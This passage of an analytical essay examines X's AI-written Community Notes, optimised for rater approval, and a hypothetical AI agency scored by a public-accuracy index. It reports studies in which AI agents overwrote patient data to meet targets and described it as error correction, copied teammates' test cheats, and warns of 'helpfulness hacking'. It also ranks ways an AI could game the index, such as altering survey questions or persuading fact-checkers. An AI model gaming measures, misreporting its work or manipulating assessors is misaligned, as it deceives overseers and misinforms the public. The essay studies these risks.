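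This is a clever way to stop one side from outvoting the other, but the equation has no term for whether a note is true. It gives 0.83 to a false note that both sides like and 0.33 to a true note that one side rejects. The note intercept is a good proxy for accuracy only if raters check what they approve and people on opposite sides don't often make the same mistake.

### The rules for AI writers

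Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, the company behind X, describe the rules for AI writers in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. A new AI writer first submits 50 trial notes. Nearly all must have working links and pass an abuse filter, and enough must score well on a model that predicts whether raters will think a note addresses the claim without adding opinion. None of these checks tests whether the notes are accurate.

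After that, the number of notes a writer may submit each day depends on its hit rate:

hit rate = (helpful notes − not helpful notes) / all notes counted.

| Helpful | Not helpful | Undecided | Hit rate | Daily limit | Helpful notes a day at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 5 | 80 | 10% | 50 | 7.5 |
| 20 | 5 | 75 | 15% | 200 | 40 |
| 25 | 5 | 70 | 20% | 500 | 125 |

The reward for helpful notes rises steeply. An AI writer that turns ten of every hundred notes from undecided into helpful can have almost 17 times as many notes shown. This increase takes time because the writer's limit is also capped at five times its recent daily average. The formula doesn't apply to human writers. On notes with enough ratings to judge, they average 10.4% helpful and 9.0% not helpful, and subtracting the second from the first gives a hit rate of 1.4%. An AI writer with that record could submit about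 five notes a day.

X has good reason to be strict, because AI systems could easily produce more notes than volunteers can rate. A note needs about ten ratings before X shows it, and over half of undecided notes never get that many. One version of the hit rate leaves out undecided notes with fewer than ten ratings, so that writers aren't penalized for choosing obscure posts.

But an accurate note that divides raters still counts against its writer. In *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, DiResta looked at 60 notes proposed on posts that spread a false rumour about the vote count. Of these, 51 were accurate, including 13 by AI writers, and X showed none of them. Most had plenty of ratings but no consensus. If an AI writer with the record in the table's bottom row added 50 accurate notes like these, its hit rate would fall from 20% to about 13%, and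 its daily limit from 500 to 150. An AI writer optimised only for its daily limit would therefore not write notes about the rumour.

### The largest AI writer

In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of all the notes that X showed, according to the news site Indicator. DiResta (2026), in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, later reported that X itself runs the six AI writers that dominate the programme. X's main system, the Community Writer, uses the same public interface as outside developers' systems and has to follow the same quota rules. Miller and colleagues describe its aim as maximising the number of helpful notes available to users. It works in four steps:

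1. A model predicts which posts will earn a helpful note, using each post's content, its author's history and how people have engaged with it.
2. Two versions of Grok, the company's language model, research the post and draft notes. One of them has had extra training on what people previously found helpful. Each can write up to three drafts, and the model from the entry test picks the best.
3. Several filters reject weak drafts. One predicts whether raters will find the note helpful, and another compares it with recent successes and failures.
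4. After submission, a further model checks the incoming ratings every minute and deletes notes that are doing badly, sometimes after only three ratings.

In June 2026 the largest feed contained 682,889 candidate posts. The first model kept 17% of them. The system drafted notes for 76,787 posts, submitted notes on 8,981, and received a helpful rating on 946.

Accuracy plays a part in the system. Both versions of Grok can search the web, and either can decline to write a note if a post isn't misleading. One filter compares the pictures in a post with those in the sources a note cites. But X trained or tuned the models that choose posts, score drafts and delete notes to predict ratings, so a false note that raters would like could pass all of them.

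The system does very well by its own measure. It wrote 41% of the notes proposed on X and 52% of those shown, while using only 22% of all ratings. For each rating it used, it got nearly four times as many notes shown as all other writers combined. It also submitted the first surviving note on 60% of the posts where it and another writer both proposed one. Notes have historically appeared after about 80% of a post's engagement, according to *Needs More Ratings* (2026), so faster notes should do more good if they are accurate.

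Deleting notes could have been an easy way to game the hit rate. A writer with 15 helpful, 5 not helpful and 80 undecided notes could delete all 5 not helpful notes and 45 undecided ones, raising its hit rate from 10% to 30%. X prevents this by counting deleted notes in the denominator.

Deleting notes still gives a writer a smaller advantage, because a verdict of "not helpful" subtracts one from the numerator, while a note deleted before the verdict presumably subtracts nothing. If the same writer deleted its five worst notes in time, its hit rate would be 15% instead of 10%, and it could submit 200 notes a day instead of 50. Miller and colleagues report that many of the Community Writer's notes do disappear before they reach that verdict, and they count deleted notes as low-quality in their own evaluation. Deletion isn't simply gaming, since it spares volunteers from rating bad notes. But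 a writer with a good deletion model gets a higher hit rate than one that writes equally good notes and leaves them up.

### Helpfulness hacking

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) proposes training AI writers through "reinforcement learning from community feedback". A model learns to predict how different kinds of rater would judge a note. The trainers combine these predictions into an expected note intercept and reward the AI writer for raising it.

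They warned that an AI system trained to maximise this score might become very good at writing persuasive, neutral-sounding notes that are wrong. They called this "helpfulness hacking" and expected the risk to grow as AI systems got better at assembling what looks like solid evidence for almost any claim. They also feared that notes would converge on a bland, inoffensive style. Several of the same people work on Community Notes at X, so the company must have known about the problem. Miller and colleagues don't say whether they trained Grok by this exact method, but they did train it on ratings, so the same concern applies.

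Helpfulness hacking would be hard to notice from the ratings. Suppose 95% of a writer's notes are accurate, and raters approve 30% of the accurate ones and 10% of the inaccurate ones. X then shows 29% of the writer's notes, and 1.7% of those shown are inaccurate. If training makes the inaccurate notes as convincing as the accurate ones, the writer's record improves slightly, with 30% of its notes shown, but the share of shown notes that are inaccurate nearly triples to 5%.

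To make this less likely, Li and colleagues suggested giving raters AI tools that look for flaws in a note, perhaps with one AI system arguing against it and another defending it. They also suggested rewarding writers for trying new approaches as well as for high predicted scores.

### What raters reward in AI notes

Li and Bakker ran their own AI writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. They used 108,169 ratings to compare its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts. On a scale from 0 to 1, centrist and left-leaning raters scored the AI notes about 0.1 higher than the human ones, while right-leaning raters scored them about 0.01 higher.

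Raters can also tag a note with reasons for their rating. Among raters who had some objection, 24.0% tagged AI notes as incorrect and 22.6% tagged human notes that way, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They were less likely to call the AI notes argumentative or biased (15.4% against 22.3%) and more likely to call them unnecessary (36.6% against 25.7%), often because the system had corrected a joke.

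The tags are mildly reassuring, but they can't rule out helpfulness hacking, because a rater fooled by a false note won't tag it as incorrect. The notes' sources provide better evidence. Media Bias/Fact Check, a service that rates websites, gave the AI writer's sources somewhat higher marks for credibility and factual reporting. The people who rate notes can't affect those marks, although a note can still misreport a good source.

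Li and Bakker's system was also optimized less for approval than X's. They prompted existing language models and did not train them on past ratings. They did ask for sources from across the political spectrum, partly to make the notes more widely acceptable. A model trained directly on ratings might behave differently.

R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a wider survey, found an even larger advantage for AI writers. It covers 31,464 notes that 24 AI writers produced between September 2025 and March 2026. X showed 18.0% of them, compared with 8.9% of human notes. Among notes that reached a verdict, raters found 88.8% of the AI notes helpful and 68.5% of the human ones. This second comparison measures raters' approval, though the institute, a think tank, treats it as a measure of quality. Raters often rejected AI notes that were accurate but pointless. One of the institute's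 examples is a note that correctly identified where a meme character came from but missed the joke. The raters were probably right to reject such notes, because accuracy alone doesn't make a note worth showing.

In X's collaborative notes, introduced in February 2026, Grok drafts a note, raters suggest changes, and Grok revises it. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, found that final versions had higher helpfulness scores (note intercepts) than first drafts. Scores rose by about 0.085 when a revision acted on a challenge to a claim and by about 0.081 when it acted on a formatting suggestion. Whether a suggestion could be verified made no detectable difference.

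The study is weak evidence that presentation matters a good deal to raters. If approval followed accuracy closely, evidence should matter more than formatting. The comparison of the two rests on only 285 revisions, however, so the estimates are rough, and a correct suggestion may come without a link. The study also shows that whether a note appears depends heavily on whether people rate it. X showed only 1.8% of collaborative notes, compared with 14.1% of other AI notes and 9.0% of human ones, and the median collaborative note had five raters.

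### Which claims get a note

A system that optimises for approval could avoid errors and still serve the public badly if it wrote only about claims where approval is easy to get. Professional fact-checkers who are judged by their output have a similar reason to choose easy claims.

Raters seem to favour notes on claims that are easy to check. Wack, Warren and Alam (2026), in *The Laziness of the Crowd*, studied 2,250 posts about vaccines that had at least one proposed note, and asked 382 people how believable each claim was and how hard it would be to check. X showed a note on 9.3% of the posts that people judged easiest to check, on 5.0% of those judged hardest, and on 4.6% of those with claims that were both hard to check and fairly believable.

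Writers proposed as many notes on hard claims as on easy ones, so they were not the cause. The notes on hard claims received fewer ratings, and no more negative ones, so raters apparently skipped them. Wack and colleagues also had an AI system check the posts, and it didn't find the hard claims more likely to be true. The two people who judged each post often disagreed about its difficulty, which would normally make the effect look smaller than it is.

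These posts date from January 2024 to June 2025, before AI writers arrived, so they show a bias in the ratings and not in the AI systems. But a model trained to predict which posts will earn a helpful note is likely to learn that bias. The largest feed contained 73.4% of the posts on which human writers earned a helpful note, and 55.8% remained after the Community Writer's first model filtered the feed. The model therefore dropped about a quarter of these posts in the feed, even though a helpful note was demonstrably possible on each. Some of them may have been hard to check, but the model also skips posts with too few viewers to attract ten ratings, and Miller and colleagues don't separate the two reasons.

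Some evidence suggests that AI writers don't just stick to easy subjects. According to the R Street Institute, X showed 15.8% of AI-written notes about politics and 5.7% of human-written ones, and AI notes also did better on war. AI writers could still be picking the easier posts within each subject. To test this, researchers could repeat Wack and colleagues' study with posts from 2026 and compare the difficulty of the claims that AI and human writers choose.

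The number of notes shown each day has grown by 86% since AI writers arrived, but most false posts still have none. Shortly before the American midterm elections in November 2026, the monitoring company NewsGuard found no note on 93.1% of the false election posts it examined, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026). *Fact-check?* (2026) found that, among posts users had asked to have verified, the share with a visible note ranged from 1.9% in sport to 5.1% in technology, though in every subject inaccurate posts were more likely to have one than accurate posts. Neither study has a comparable figure from before AI writers, and coverage may well have been even lower then.

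### When the raters are the problem

An AI writer that learns from ratings will also learn from dishonest ones. Truong and colleagues tested X's published algorithm on simulated ratings of notes whose true helpfulness they had set. Even when all the raters were honest, the algorithm usually failed to publish more than 40% of the helpful notes. A coordinated group of 5% to 20% of raters, depending on how polarised the rest were, could block nearly all the helpful notes with a particular political slant.

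These are simulations, and they may not capture the real system's extra defences. But people do try to influence the ratings. According to Columbia Journalism Review, the owner of a Telegram channel asked its subscribers, who number more than 160,000, to rate a note on one of the channel's false claims as unhelpful. The note had already been approved, and it lost that status about a day later. Researchers found at least twenty similar appeals by this channel and another. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) found in *Gaming Consensus* that coordinated raters could also lift some low-scoring notes over the threshold. X has since introduced countermeasures.

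AI writers could make the effect of such campaigns last longer. If a group keeps blocking notes on its own side's posts, a model trained on the results will predict that notes on these posts won't be rated helpful, and the writer will stop proposing them. The posts would then go uncorrected even after the group had lost interest. There seems to be no evidence that this has happened. Truong and colleagues' results don't address it directly, because their simulated raters judge helpfulness and the simulation has no AI writers.

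### Whether the notes have become less accurate

Before AI writers joined the volunteers, approval was apparently a good guide to accuracy. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found 97% of the COVID-19 vaccine notes it examined entirely accurate, and *Needs More Ratings* gives 98% for vaccine notes judged by medical professionals. Vaccines have unusually clear authorities, so notes on politics may have been less accurate.

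A Goodhart effect would weaken the link between helpfulness ratings and accuracy now that AI systems are optimised for approval. Nobody seems to have checked whether this has happened. Miller and colleagues report the Community Writer's speed, views and ratings, but no measure of whether its notes are true. The nearest substitute is Li and Bakker's "incorrect" tags, which come from the same raters whose approval the systems are optimised for.

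Individual mistakes by AI note writers are easy to find. Columbia Journalism Review reports that an AI writer called Zesty Walnut Grackle wrote a false note about a protest video, and that a screenshot of the note spread even though raters never approved it. During the Los Angeles election, X's collaborative tool verified a screenshot of the supposed vote count but not the claim people were making about it. In both cases, the rating system worked as intended and withheld approval.

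The evidence that X selects AI notes for raters' approval is strong, because this selection is built into the quota formula and into the Community Writer's choice of posts, drafts and deletions. Such selection could explain the high ratings of AI notes, but so could better writing. There is also good evidence that accurate notes often fail to win approval, as in Los Angeles, though this problem began before the AI writers. No study so far shows whether the notes people see have become less accurate.

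Testing whether AI-written notes are less accurate than human ones would not be expensive. If 97% of human notes and 94% of AI notes are accurate, experts who checked about 750 of each would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. X published nearly 61,000 helpful notes between the arrival of AI writers and May 2026, and the data are open to anyone.

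## What an AI told to maximise society's accuracy would likely exploit

AI note writers have a narrow job, and people rate each note they write. A government could instead put an AI system in charge of making the public better informed and judge its success by a single index. No country appears to have done this, so any account of what the AI would do is inference. But researchers have studied how AI agents behave when given a target, and how well AI systems change people's beliefs.

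Suppose the AI runs a public information agency in a country of 50 million adults, and the government scores it each year on

index = ½K + ½(1 − P).

K is the knowledge score from a survey in which people mark 20 statements, 16 false and 4 true, as "true", "false" or "don't know". For the average statement, 60% of people answer correctly, 20% answer wrongly and 20% say they don't know. P is the prevalence of misinformation in a view-weighted sample of 500 posts. Fact-checkers labelled 50 of the posts as misinformation, 250 as credible and 200 as unverifiable (mostly opinion), so P is 10%. The index is 30 + 45 = 75 out of 100. Eliminating misinformation would add only 5 points, while perfect survey answers would add 20.

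The argument for expecting trouble goes like this:

1. The index records survey answers and fact-checkers' labels, not what people believe.
2. Some ways of raising it leave people's beliefs no more accurate, or make them less accurate.
3. Some of these ways cost less than teaching people.
4. A strong optimiser will find them and use them.
5. Existing checks do not make them costly.
6. So the AI will probably raise the index at least partly in ways that don't improve public accuracy.

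### Answers, labels and beliefs

The first premise is true by construction, but it may be harmless. A thermometer records the height of a column of liquid, and doctors can still use it to check for fever. Survey answers, too, are usually decent evidence of belief. The difference between answers and beliefs matters only if something can change the answers without changing the beliefs.

Removing the "don't know" option would raise the index without anyone learning anything. If the 20% who used to choose it now guess, half of them will be right, K will rise to 70%, and the index will rise by 5 points, as much as it would if the agency eliminated misinformation.

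AI developers have the same problem with their own tests. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that language models keep producing confident falsehoods partly because most evaluations penalise uncertain answers, so a model that guesses scores better than one that answers "I don't know". *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) later found that 75.3% of models' wrong answers contained no hedge. People might also pick up the habit of guessing confidently, though this is a guess, and an agency could certainly encourage it with a slogan such as "always give your best answer".

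A fair objection to the second premise is that some shortcuts, such as getting people to memorise the answers or deleting popular false posts, also do some good. Shortcuts will often game the index and teach people something at the same time, so a rise in the index could overstate a real improvement. But other changes, such as removing the "don't know" option, can raise the index with no real improvement.

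### Whether teaching is cheaper

The premise that shortcuts are easier than teaching is more doubtful, because AI systems have turned out to be good teachers. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), people told GPT-4 Turbo about a conspiracy theory they believed, and it responded to the evidence each person found convincing. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the AI's claims true, 0.8% misleading and none false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*.

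The study's main finding looks sound, although the study has since needed corrections. In June 2026 *Science* issued an expression of concern because of faults in the public dataset and inconsistent screening of participants, according to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*. Costello, Pennycook and Rand's corrected dataset, posted that September, covers 2,044 believers and still shows a fall of about 20% that lasted two months. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan also said that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*.

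Later experiments show why it works. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, removed one part of the conversations at a time. In their second experiment, belief fell by 14.6 points on a 100-point scale after a full conversation, compared with 1.4 points among people who chatted with the AI about something unrelated. A single tailored message produced about 79% of the effect. In the first experiment, telling people beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds made no detectable difference, but telling the AI to persuade without facts or reasoning reduced the fall from 10.9 points to 3.8. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, an experiment with 955 participants, found that the conversations work even when people think the AI is human, so people don't seem to be deferring to a machine.

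In *Just the Facts*, 16.8% of the believers who read a single message moved from the "true" half of the scale to the "false" half, compared with 1.5% of the control group. If messages worked equally well on the 20% of adults who get each survey statement wrong, honest teaching with one message per statement would raise K by about 3 points and the index by 1.5. That would take a billion messages. An AI could write them cheaply, but if each took two minutes to read, the public would have to spend 33 million hours reading. The agency could gain the same 1.5 points by emailing an instruction to remove "don't know" from 6 of the 20 statements.

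This estimate is slightly biased against teaching because it leaves out people who don't know the answer, who are probably easier to teach than those who believe the opposite. It may also be biased in favour of teaching, because the experiments recruited people to sit and read. Even if teaching worked three times as well, it would still cost far more than the email.

The objection is therefore partly right. When the AI has to change people's minds, evidence seems to work much better than persuasion without evidence, so honest teaching may well be the easiest way to correct a false belief. But changing the survey or the labels is easier still, because it doesn't involve the public. An AI that couldn't influence either one might teach honestly because it had no easier option.

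The AI's teaching could still become less honest as it got better at persuading. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 19 language models argued for positions on 707 political issues in conversations with 76,977 people in Britain. The models persuaded best when they made many factual claims, and the methods that made them more persuasive also made them less accurate. When told to concentrate on information, one version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive settings, the AI made 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, of which 29.7% (about 6.6 claims) were inaccurate. The average across conversations was 5.6 claims, of which 16.0% (about 0.9) were inaccurate.

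The false claims seem to have been a by-product. When the researchers told one model to fabricate information, its accuracy fell further but it became no more persuasive. They didn't test whether people believed the false claims, although between 36% and 42% of the change in people's political opinions remained after a month. Such errors are worrying for the agency because a false claim in a private chat appears in neither half of the index, unless it concerns one of the 20 statements.

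### Whether the AI would take the shortcuts

AI models sometimes break rules to meet a performance target. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 40 simulated work tasks in which a performance target conflicted with an ethical, legal or safety rule. In one task, an agent had to invite at least 50 eligible patients a day to join a clinical trial, but only 30 patients met the medical cut-off. One model overwrote the test results of 25 other patients so that they qualified, and described this as correcting errors in the data. Across all the tasks, models deliberately broke a rule in 0% to 62.8% of runs, and most did so in at least 25%.

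Claude Opus 4.7 committed no violations in 80 runs, so a model can have a target and still respect the limits on how to reach it. This gives some support to the reasonable expectation that a capable model would understand what the government meant by "accuracy" and pursue that. But understanding the limits doesn't guarantee that a model will respect them. Eleven models committed violations, and when the researchers later asked each to judge its own, seven rated at least 82% of them unethical. Newer models weren't reliably better. The violation rate fell in five model families and rose in four.

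Behaviour also depended on the setting in ways that would be hard to predict. Models manipulated experimental data in 66.7% of runs when preparing a journal submission, but in 4.5% when preparing a grant renewal with almost the same task. Good conduct in one setting may therefore be weak evidence of good conduct in another. Li, Fung and colleagues describe their benchmark as a stress test, not an estimate of how often this happens in practice, and they relied on AI judges without human verification.

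Pressure to hit a target may also matter. In *CoffeeBench* (2026), a simulated coffee market, the researchers found no misconduct by AI agents that simply tried to maximise net income. A government that asks the AI to do its best might run less risk than one that demands an index of 85 by next year. This is only a guess, since Li, Fung and colleagues found fairly small differences between ordering a result and merely describing it as desirable.

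An AI could also game the index without intending to break any rules. If it estimated how much each of 10,000 possible policies would raise the index and recommended the top 100, policies that mostly affect the measurement would be overrepresented, because a policy can rank highly by raising the index without improving accuracy. Under El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rule of thumb for thick-tailed errors, choosing the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995 between measure and goal, and no survey of public knowledge comes close to that. They also warn that an algorithm's errors can become thick-tailed because it changes its environment, so a measure that looked safe in old data could fail once the AI started acting on it. A model that understood the goal could discard the bad policies, but only if someone had asked it to judge them by something other than the index.

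### Whether existing checks would stop it

A real agency has more people watching it than a test environment does. Statisticians, auditors, journalists and opposition politicians could all notice a changed questionnaire. In a country with an independent statistics office, the premise that checks don't work could be false. Li, Fung and colleagues also put loopholes in some of their test tasks on purpose.

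Checks on individual decisions can miss the combined effect of those decisions. In *EAIR* (2026), teams of AI agents dealing with customers had a limit of $40 a quarter on payments, and each agent could approve up to $20 alone. The teams broke the limit in 48 of 60 trials, and in 47 of those they did so through payments that were each allowed under the rules. An information agency could do something similar by rewording a confusing statement in March, adding neutral keywords in June and narrowing a definition in September. Each change might have a good reason and pass review, but together they would make this year's index incomparable with last year's.

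An AI-run agency would probably also use many agents, and these might learn shortcuts from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means earning a good score by exploiting flaws in the grading. The agents worked on programming problems in which one test was faulty, so every correct solution failed it. Their instructions forbade them to write code that cheated to pass the test, and told them to report any problem they couldn't solve as specified.

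Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model. Only 7% of its agents cheated when working alone, but 94% did after seeing a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted. Even though an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat on the team's record cheated too. A teammate's warning worked well if it came early. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, compared with 82% when the system had already accepted it.

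The cheating didn't always spread. A fresh agent that took over with only its predecessor's notes cheated on a new problem about as often as it would have anyway, and Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated after seeing an accepted cheat. These results come from programming tasks, so we can only infer that regional information offices would copy one another's survey tricks in the same way. But the offices would share a record of which methods raised the score, and a record like that spread the cheating in these tasks.

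### The likely routes, ranked

The table ranks seven ways to raise the index by how attractive they would be to an AI that weighed the resources needed against the chance of discovery. For comparison, it shows what each would take to add 1.5 points. The figures are calculated from the invented example, not observed, except that the teaching row uses the measured effect of a single message.

| Rank | Route | What would add 1.5 points | Cost | What would reveal it |
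|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Influencing questions, definitions or samples | Removing "don't know" from 6 of 20 statements | Almost nothing | Running the old version again |
| 2 | Persuading the assessors | Fact-checkers relabel 15 of the 50 false posts as opinion | Low | A separate team labelling the same posts |
| 3 | Drilling answers | 15% of adults memorise four answers they would have missed | Moderate | Rephrased statements |
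| 4 | Encouraging blanket disbelief | People become 5 points more likely to reject each statement | Moderate | Falling scores on true statements |
| 5 | Flooding the denominator with trivial truths | Views of credible posts rise by 86% | Moderate to high | A sample full of trivia |
| 6 | Reducing the number of checkable claims | 30% of factual posts, true and false alike, become vague opinions | High | A rising share of unverifiable posts |
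| 7 | Changing the world to fit the answer key | A new law makes 80% of people right about one statement instead of 20% | High | The law itself |
| – | Honest teaching | Every adult reads one tailored message per statement | High | Nothing to hide |

Changing the measurement comes first because it needs no cooperation from the public and usually has an innocent explanation, such as fixing a bad survey question. The closest observed case is the overwritten patient records, where the agent changed who counted as eligible without changing anything about the patients.

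Persuading the assessors would be nearly as easy, because there are so few of them. The agency could send fact-checkers a helpful, well-sourced briefing on every doubtful post. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with elite debaters, including four world champions, and found the AI more persuasive. Nobody seems to have tested AI persuasion on working fact-checkers, who may be harder to persuade than ordinary participants. But the briefings wouldn't have to contain anything false, and the result would look like honest disagreement about borderline cases. This would resemble the "helpfulness hacking" that Li, De and colleagues feared among raters of Community Notes.

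Drilling and blanket disbelief both require a public campaign. Disbelief may take less effort to promote, since one message ("don't fall for it") covers all 16 false statements, while drilling has to cover each answer. Drilling still ranks higher because it is easier to defend. An agency that publishes correct answers is at least nominally doing its job, while one that makes people doubt true statements leaves evidence of harm in its own survey. If the survey contained only false statements, that evidence would disappear and disbelief would probably rank higher.

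An AI could flood platforms with true posts about trivial facts, such as the boiling point of water, but this would raise measured accuracy only if people looked at them, because the sample is weighted by views. There is some evidence of similar padding from attempts to train chatbots to be factual. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), a model rewarded only for the share of its claims that were correct improved that share by 24.7 percentage points, partly by adding true statements that were less relevant to the question. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) found that the reward from that method rose with the number of true but irrelevant claims, although other methods' answers contained about as many of them.

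Amatya and colleagues also observed the opposite strategy of making fewer claims. One method produced a model whose biographies contained an average of 0.4 supported facts, compared with 12 for the untrained model, and it scored highest for precision. The social equivalent would be an agency that made people nervous about stating facts in public. If 30% of factual posts turned into vague opinions, prevalence would fall from 10% to 7%, and people would see 30% fewer credible posts. The survey half of the index would then encourage people to answer questions even when they don't know the answer, while the prevalence half would discourage them from posting facts they do know.

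The strangest route is to change the world to match what people believe, because this can raise accuracy without deceiving anyone. Suppose 80% of people wrongly believe that shops must refund unwanted goods. If parliament passes a law requiring it, those people become right, and public accuracy rises even though nobody has learned anything. Whether or not the law is good, raising the index is a poor reason to pass it. An easier but worse version is to change the official record. If most people wrongly think that recorded crime rose last year, the police could log trivial incidents until the figures showed a rise.

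The order of the middle routes is uncertain, and honest teaching could rank above several of them. It takes a lot of the public's time but carries no risk of exposure, so an AI that took that risk seriously might choose it over every route below the second row.

### When the answer key is wrong

If one of the survey's official answers is wrong, an AI that does exactly what the index rewards will make the public less accurate, and the better it teaches, the more damage it will do. In March 2020 the World Health Organization told the public that COVID-19 was not airborne, but it later accepted that the virus spreads through the air. A survey designed that spring would probably have marked "airborne" as the wrong answer, and an effective AI could have talked millions of people out of a true belief before the advice changed.

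AI systems appear to be about as good at spreading errors as at correcting them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked people to discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued either for it or against it. With GPT-4o's safeguards removed, belief rose by 13.6 points when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. People also thought the AI arguing for the theory made stronger arguments and told them more that was new. So if the answer key used to score accuracy were wrong, feedback from satisfied users wouldn't reveal it.

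Telling the AI to use only accurate arguments reduced how much the standard version of GPT-4o raised belief in the theories, from 11.9 points to 4.6. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote them even without that instruction, and people who talked to it ended up believing the theory less. However, these theories were overwhelmingly false, and the models could identify them as false. When the official answer is wrong, the AI's sources may well contain the same mistake, and an honest AI would then spread it. In spring 2020, for example, it could have cited the World Health Organization in support of such a mistake.

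Vaid's experiments cover the other possibility, in which the agents can tell that the key is wrong. The faulty test was in effect a wrong answer key, and an honest agent had to fail it or report it. Claude Opus 5.5 reported it in all 84 cases in which it had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, as we would want an agency to do if it found a mistake in its survey. But in another experiment, agents running the OpenAI model cheated 14% of the time after seeing six honest teammates fail the test, compared with 0% after seeing an empty record. Some of them seem to have concluded from their teammates' failures that honesty didn't work.

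If a share e of the answers is wrong, and the AI moves the public d points towards the official answer on every statement, then

average change in accuracy = (1 − e)d − ed = (1 − 2e)d.

If 5% of the official answers are wrong, the public still gets 90% of the benefit. That would be tolerable if the errors concerned minor matters, but the AI has a reason to concentrate its effort on statements where few people give the official answer, because it gains most there. Those include the statements where the public is right and the official answer is wrong.

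Suppose the answer key for 100 statements has 5 wrong answers, and the public scores below 30% on 10 of the correctly keyed statements and 4 of the wrongly keyed ones. The key is wrong for 29% of these 14 statements, compared with 5% of all 100. An AI that works only on the 14 will make people more accurate on 10 and less accurate on 4, so the average gain is 43% of d, instead of the 90% it would achieve by working on all 100.

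Corrections can undo the damage. After a second conversation in which the AI rebutted its own false claims, participants in the conspiracy experiment believed the theory less than they had at the start. But until somebody fixes the key, every such correction lowers the index, so the agency has no incentive to make it. The list of low-scoring statements would be more useful to whoever maintains the key, who could check those entries first for mistakes.

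## Measures that are harder to game

An AI, ministry or platform in charge of an accuracy index could game it most easily by changing the questions, definitions or samples, or by winning over the few people who apply them. The most valuable safeguards therefore stop an institution from controlling the measure used to judge it.

### Separate bodies for acting and measuring

A platform that both removes misinformation and reports how much is left can lower the figure by relabelling posts. Having another body do the measurement prevents this, but somebody has to pay that body and give it access to the data. Meta has twice asked outsiders to examine its figures, and both reviews were narrower than a casual reader of the announcements might have assumed.

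The first review was in 2019, when seven academics, mostly from law, criminology and the social sciences, assessed the metrics in Facebook's enforcement reports. Facebook paid them a fixed fee before they wrote their report, so the fee couldn't depend on their conclusions, according to Princeton University's *Facebook Data Transparency Advisory Group Releases Final Report* (2019). Facebook alone decided what to do with their recommendations.

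The group found the metrics reasonable and likened prevalence to official measures of crime. Plumb's *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation*, Facebook's own summary, says the group also thought the company's system for checking its reviewers' accuracy was well designed, "if executed as described". Plumb (2019), in *Exploring feedback from data and governance experts*, explains that the group saw confidential details of the method and could question the engineers, but had no access to user data and did not audit the data behind the metrics. It could therefore judge the design of the measurement, but not whether Facebook carried it out as described.

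The first of the group's 15 recommendations was to publish accuracy rates. Facebook replied that accuracy is hard to define when reasonable people disagree about a post. Meta began publishing its precision figures more than six years later.

The accountants Ernst & Young (EY) carried out the second examination. Facebook promised it in August 2020 (Sarang, *Independent Audit of Community Standards Enforcement Report Metrics*, 2020) and published the result in May 2022. The company wanted an outside check because it didn't believe it should "grade [its] own homework" (Meta, *Community Standards Enforcement Report Q1 2022*, 2022).

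In Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls Over the Calculation and Reporting*, EY gave its opinion that Meta had suitable internal controls over the preparation of its report as of 31 December 2021, and that Meta had calculated the figures for the last quarter of 2021 according to its own stated criteria, without material misstatement. EY gave no assurance about Meta's rules, or about how Meta identified, labelled or acted on posts that broke them. It also gave no opinion on the longer description of methods attached to the report. The figures covered 14 policy areas on Facebook, which did not include misinformation.

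If Meta's reviewers had missed half of the violating posts in the sample, measured prevalence would have been about half its true level, and EY's opinion could still have been correct. Meta (2022) also describes computing each metric at least twice, with separate scripts for validation. This catches arithmetic errors, but not labeling mistakes if both calculations use the same labels.

A stronger audit would draw a new sample and label it independently. This is expensive for rare violations because the sample must be large. If 0.1% of views show nudity, a sample of 10,000 views contains about ten of them, and the margin of error is about 60% of the estimate. Misinformation on contested topics is much easier to audit. If its prevalence is 10%, a sample of 500 posts gives a margin of error of under 3 percentage points.

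The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to undergo independent audits, and breaches of the Act can cost them up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover, according to Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*. Platforms pay for these audits, but auditors sometimes find against them. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, report that FTI Consulting rejected Pornhub's case against site-wide age checks and rated the platform non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. This is some evidence that the auditor is independent, but also that the first bad rating may have had little effect. Scott and Jahangir also point out that the risk reports and audits don't address whether companies are keeping users safe.

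### Random samples for outsiders

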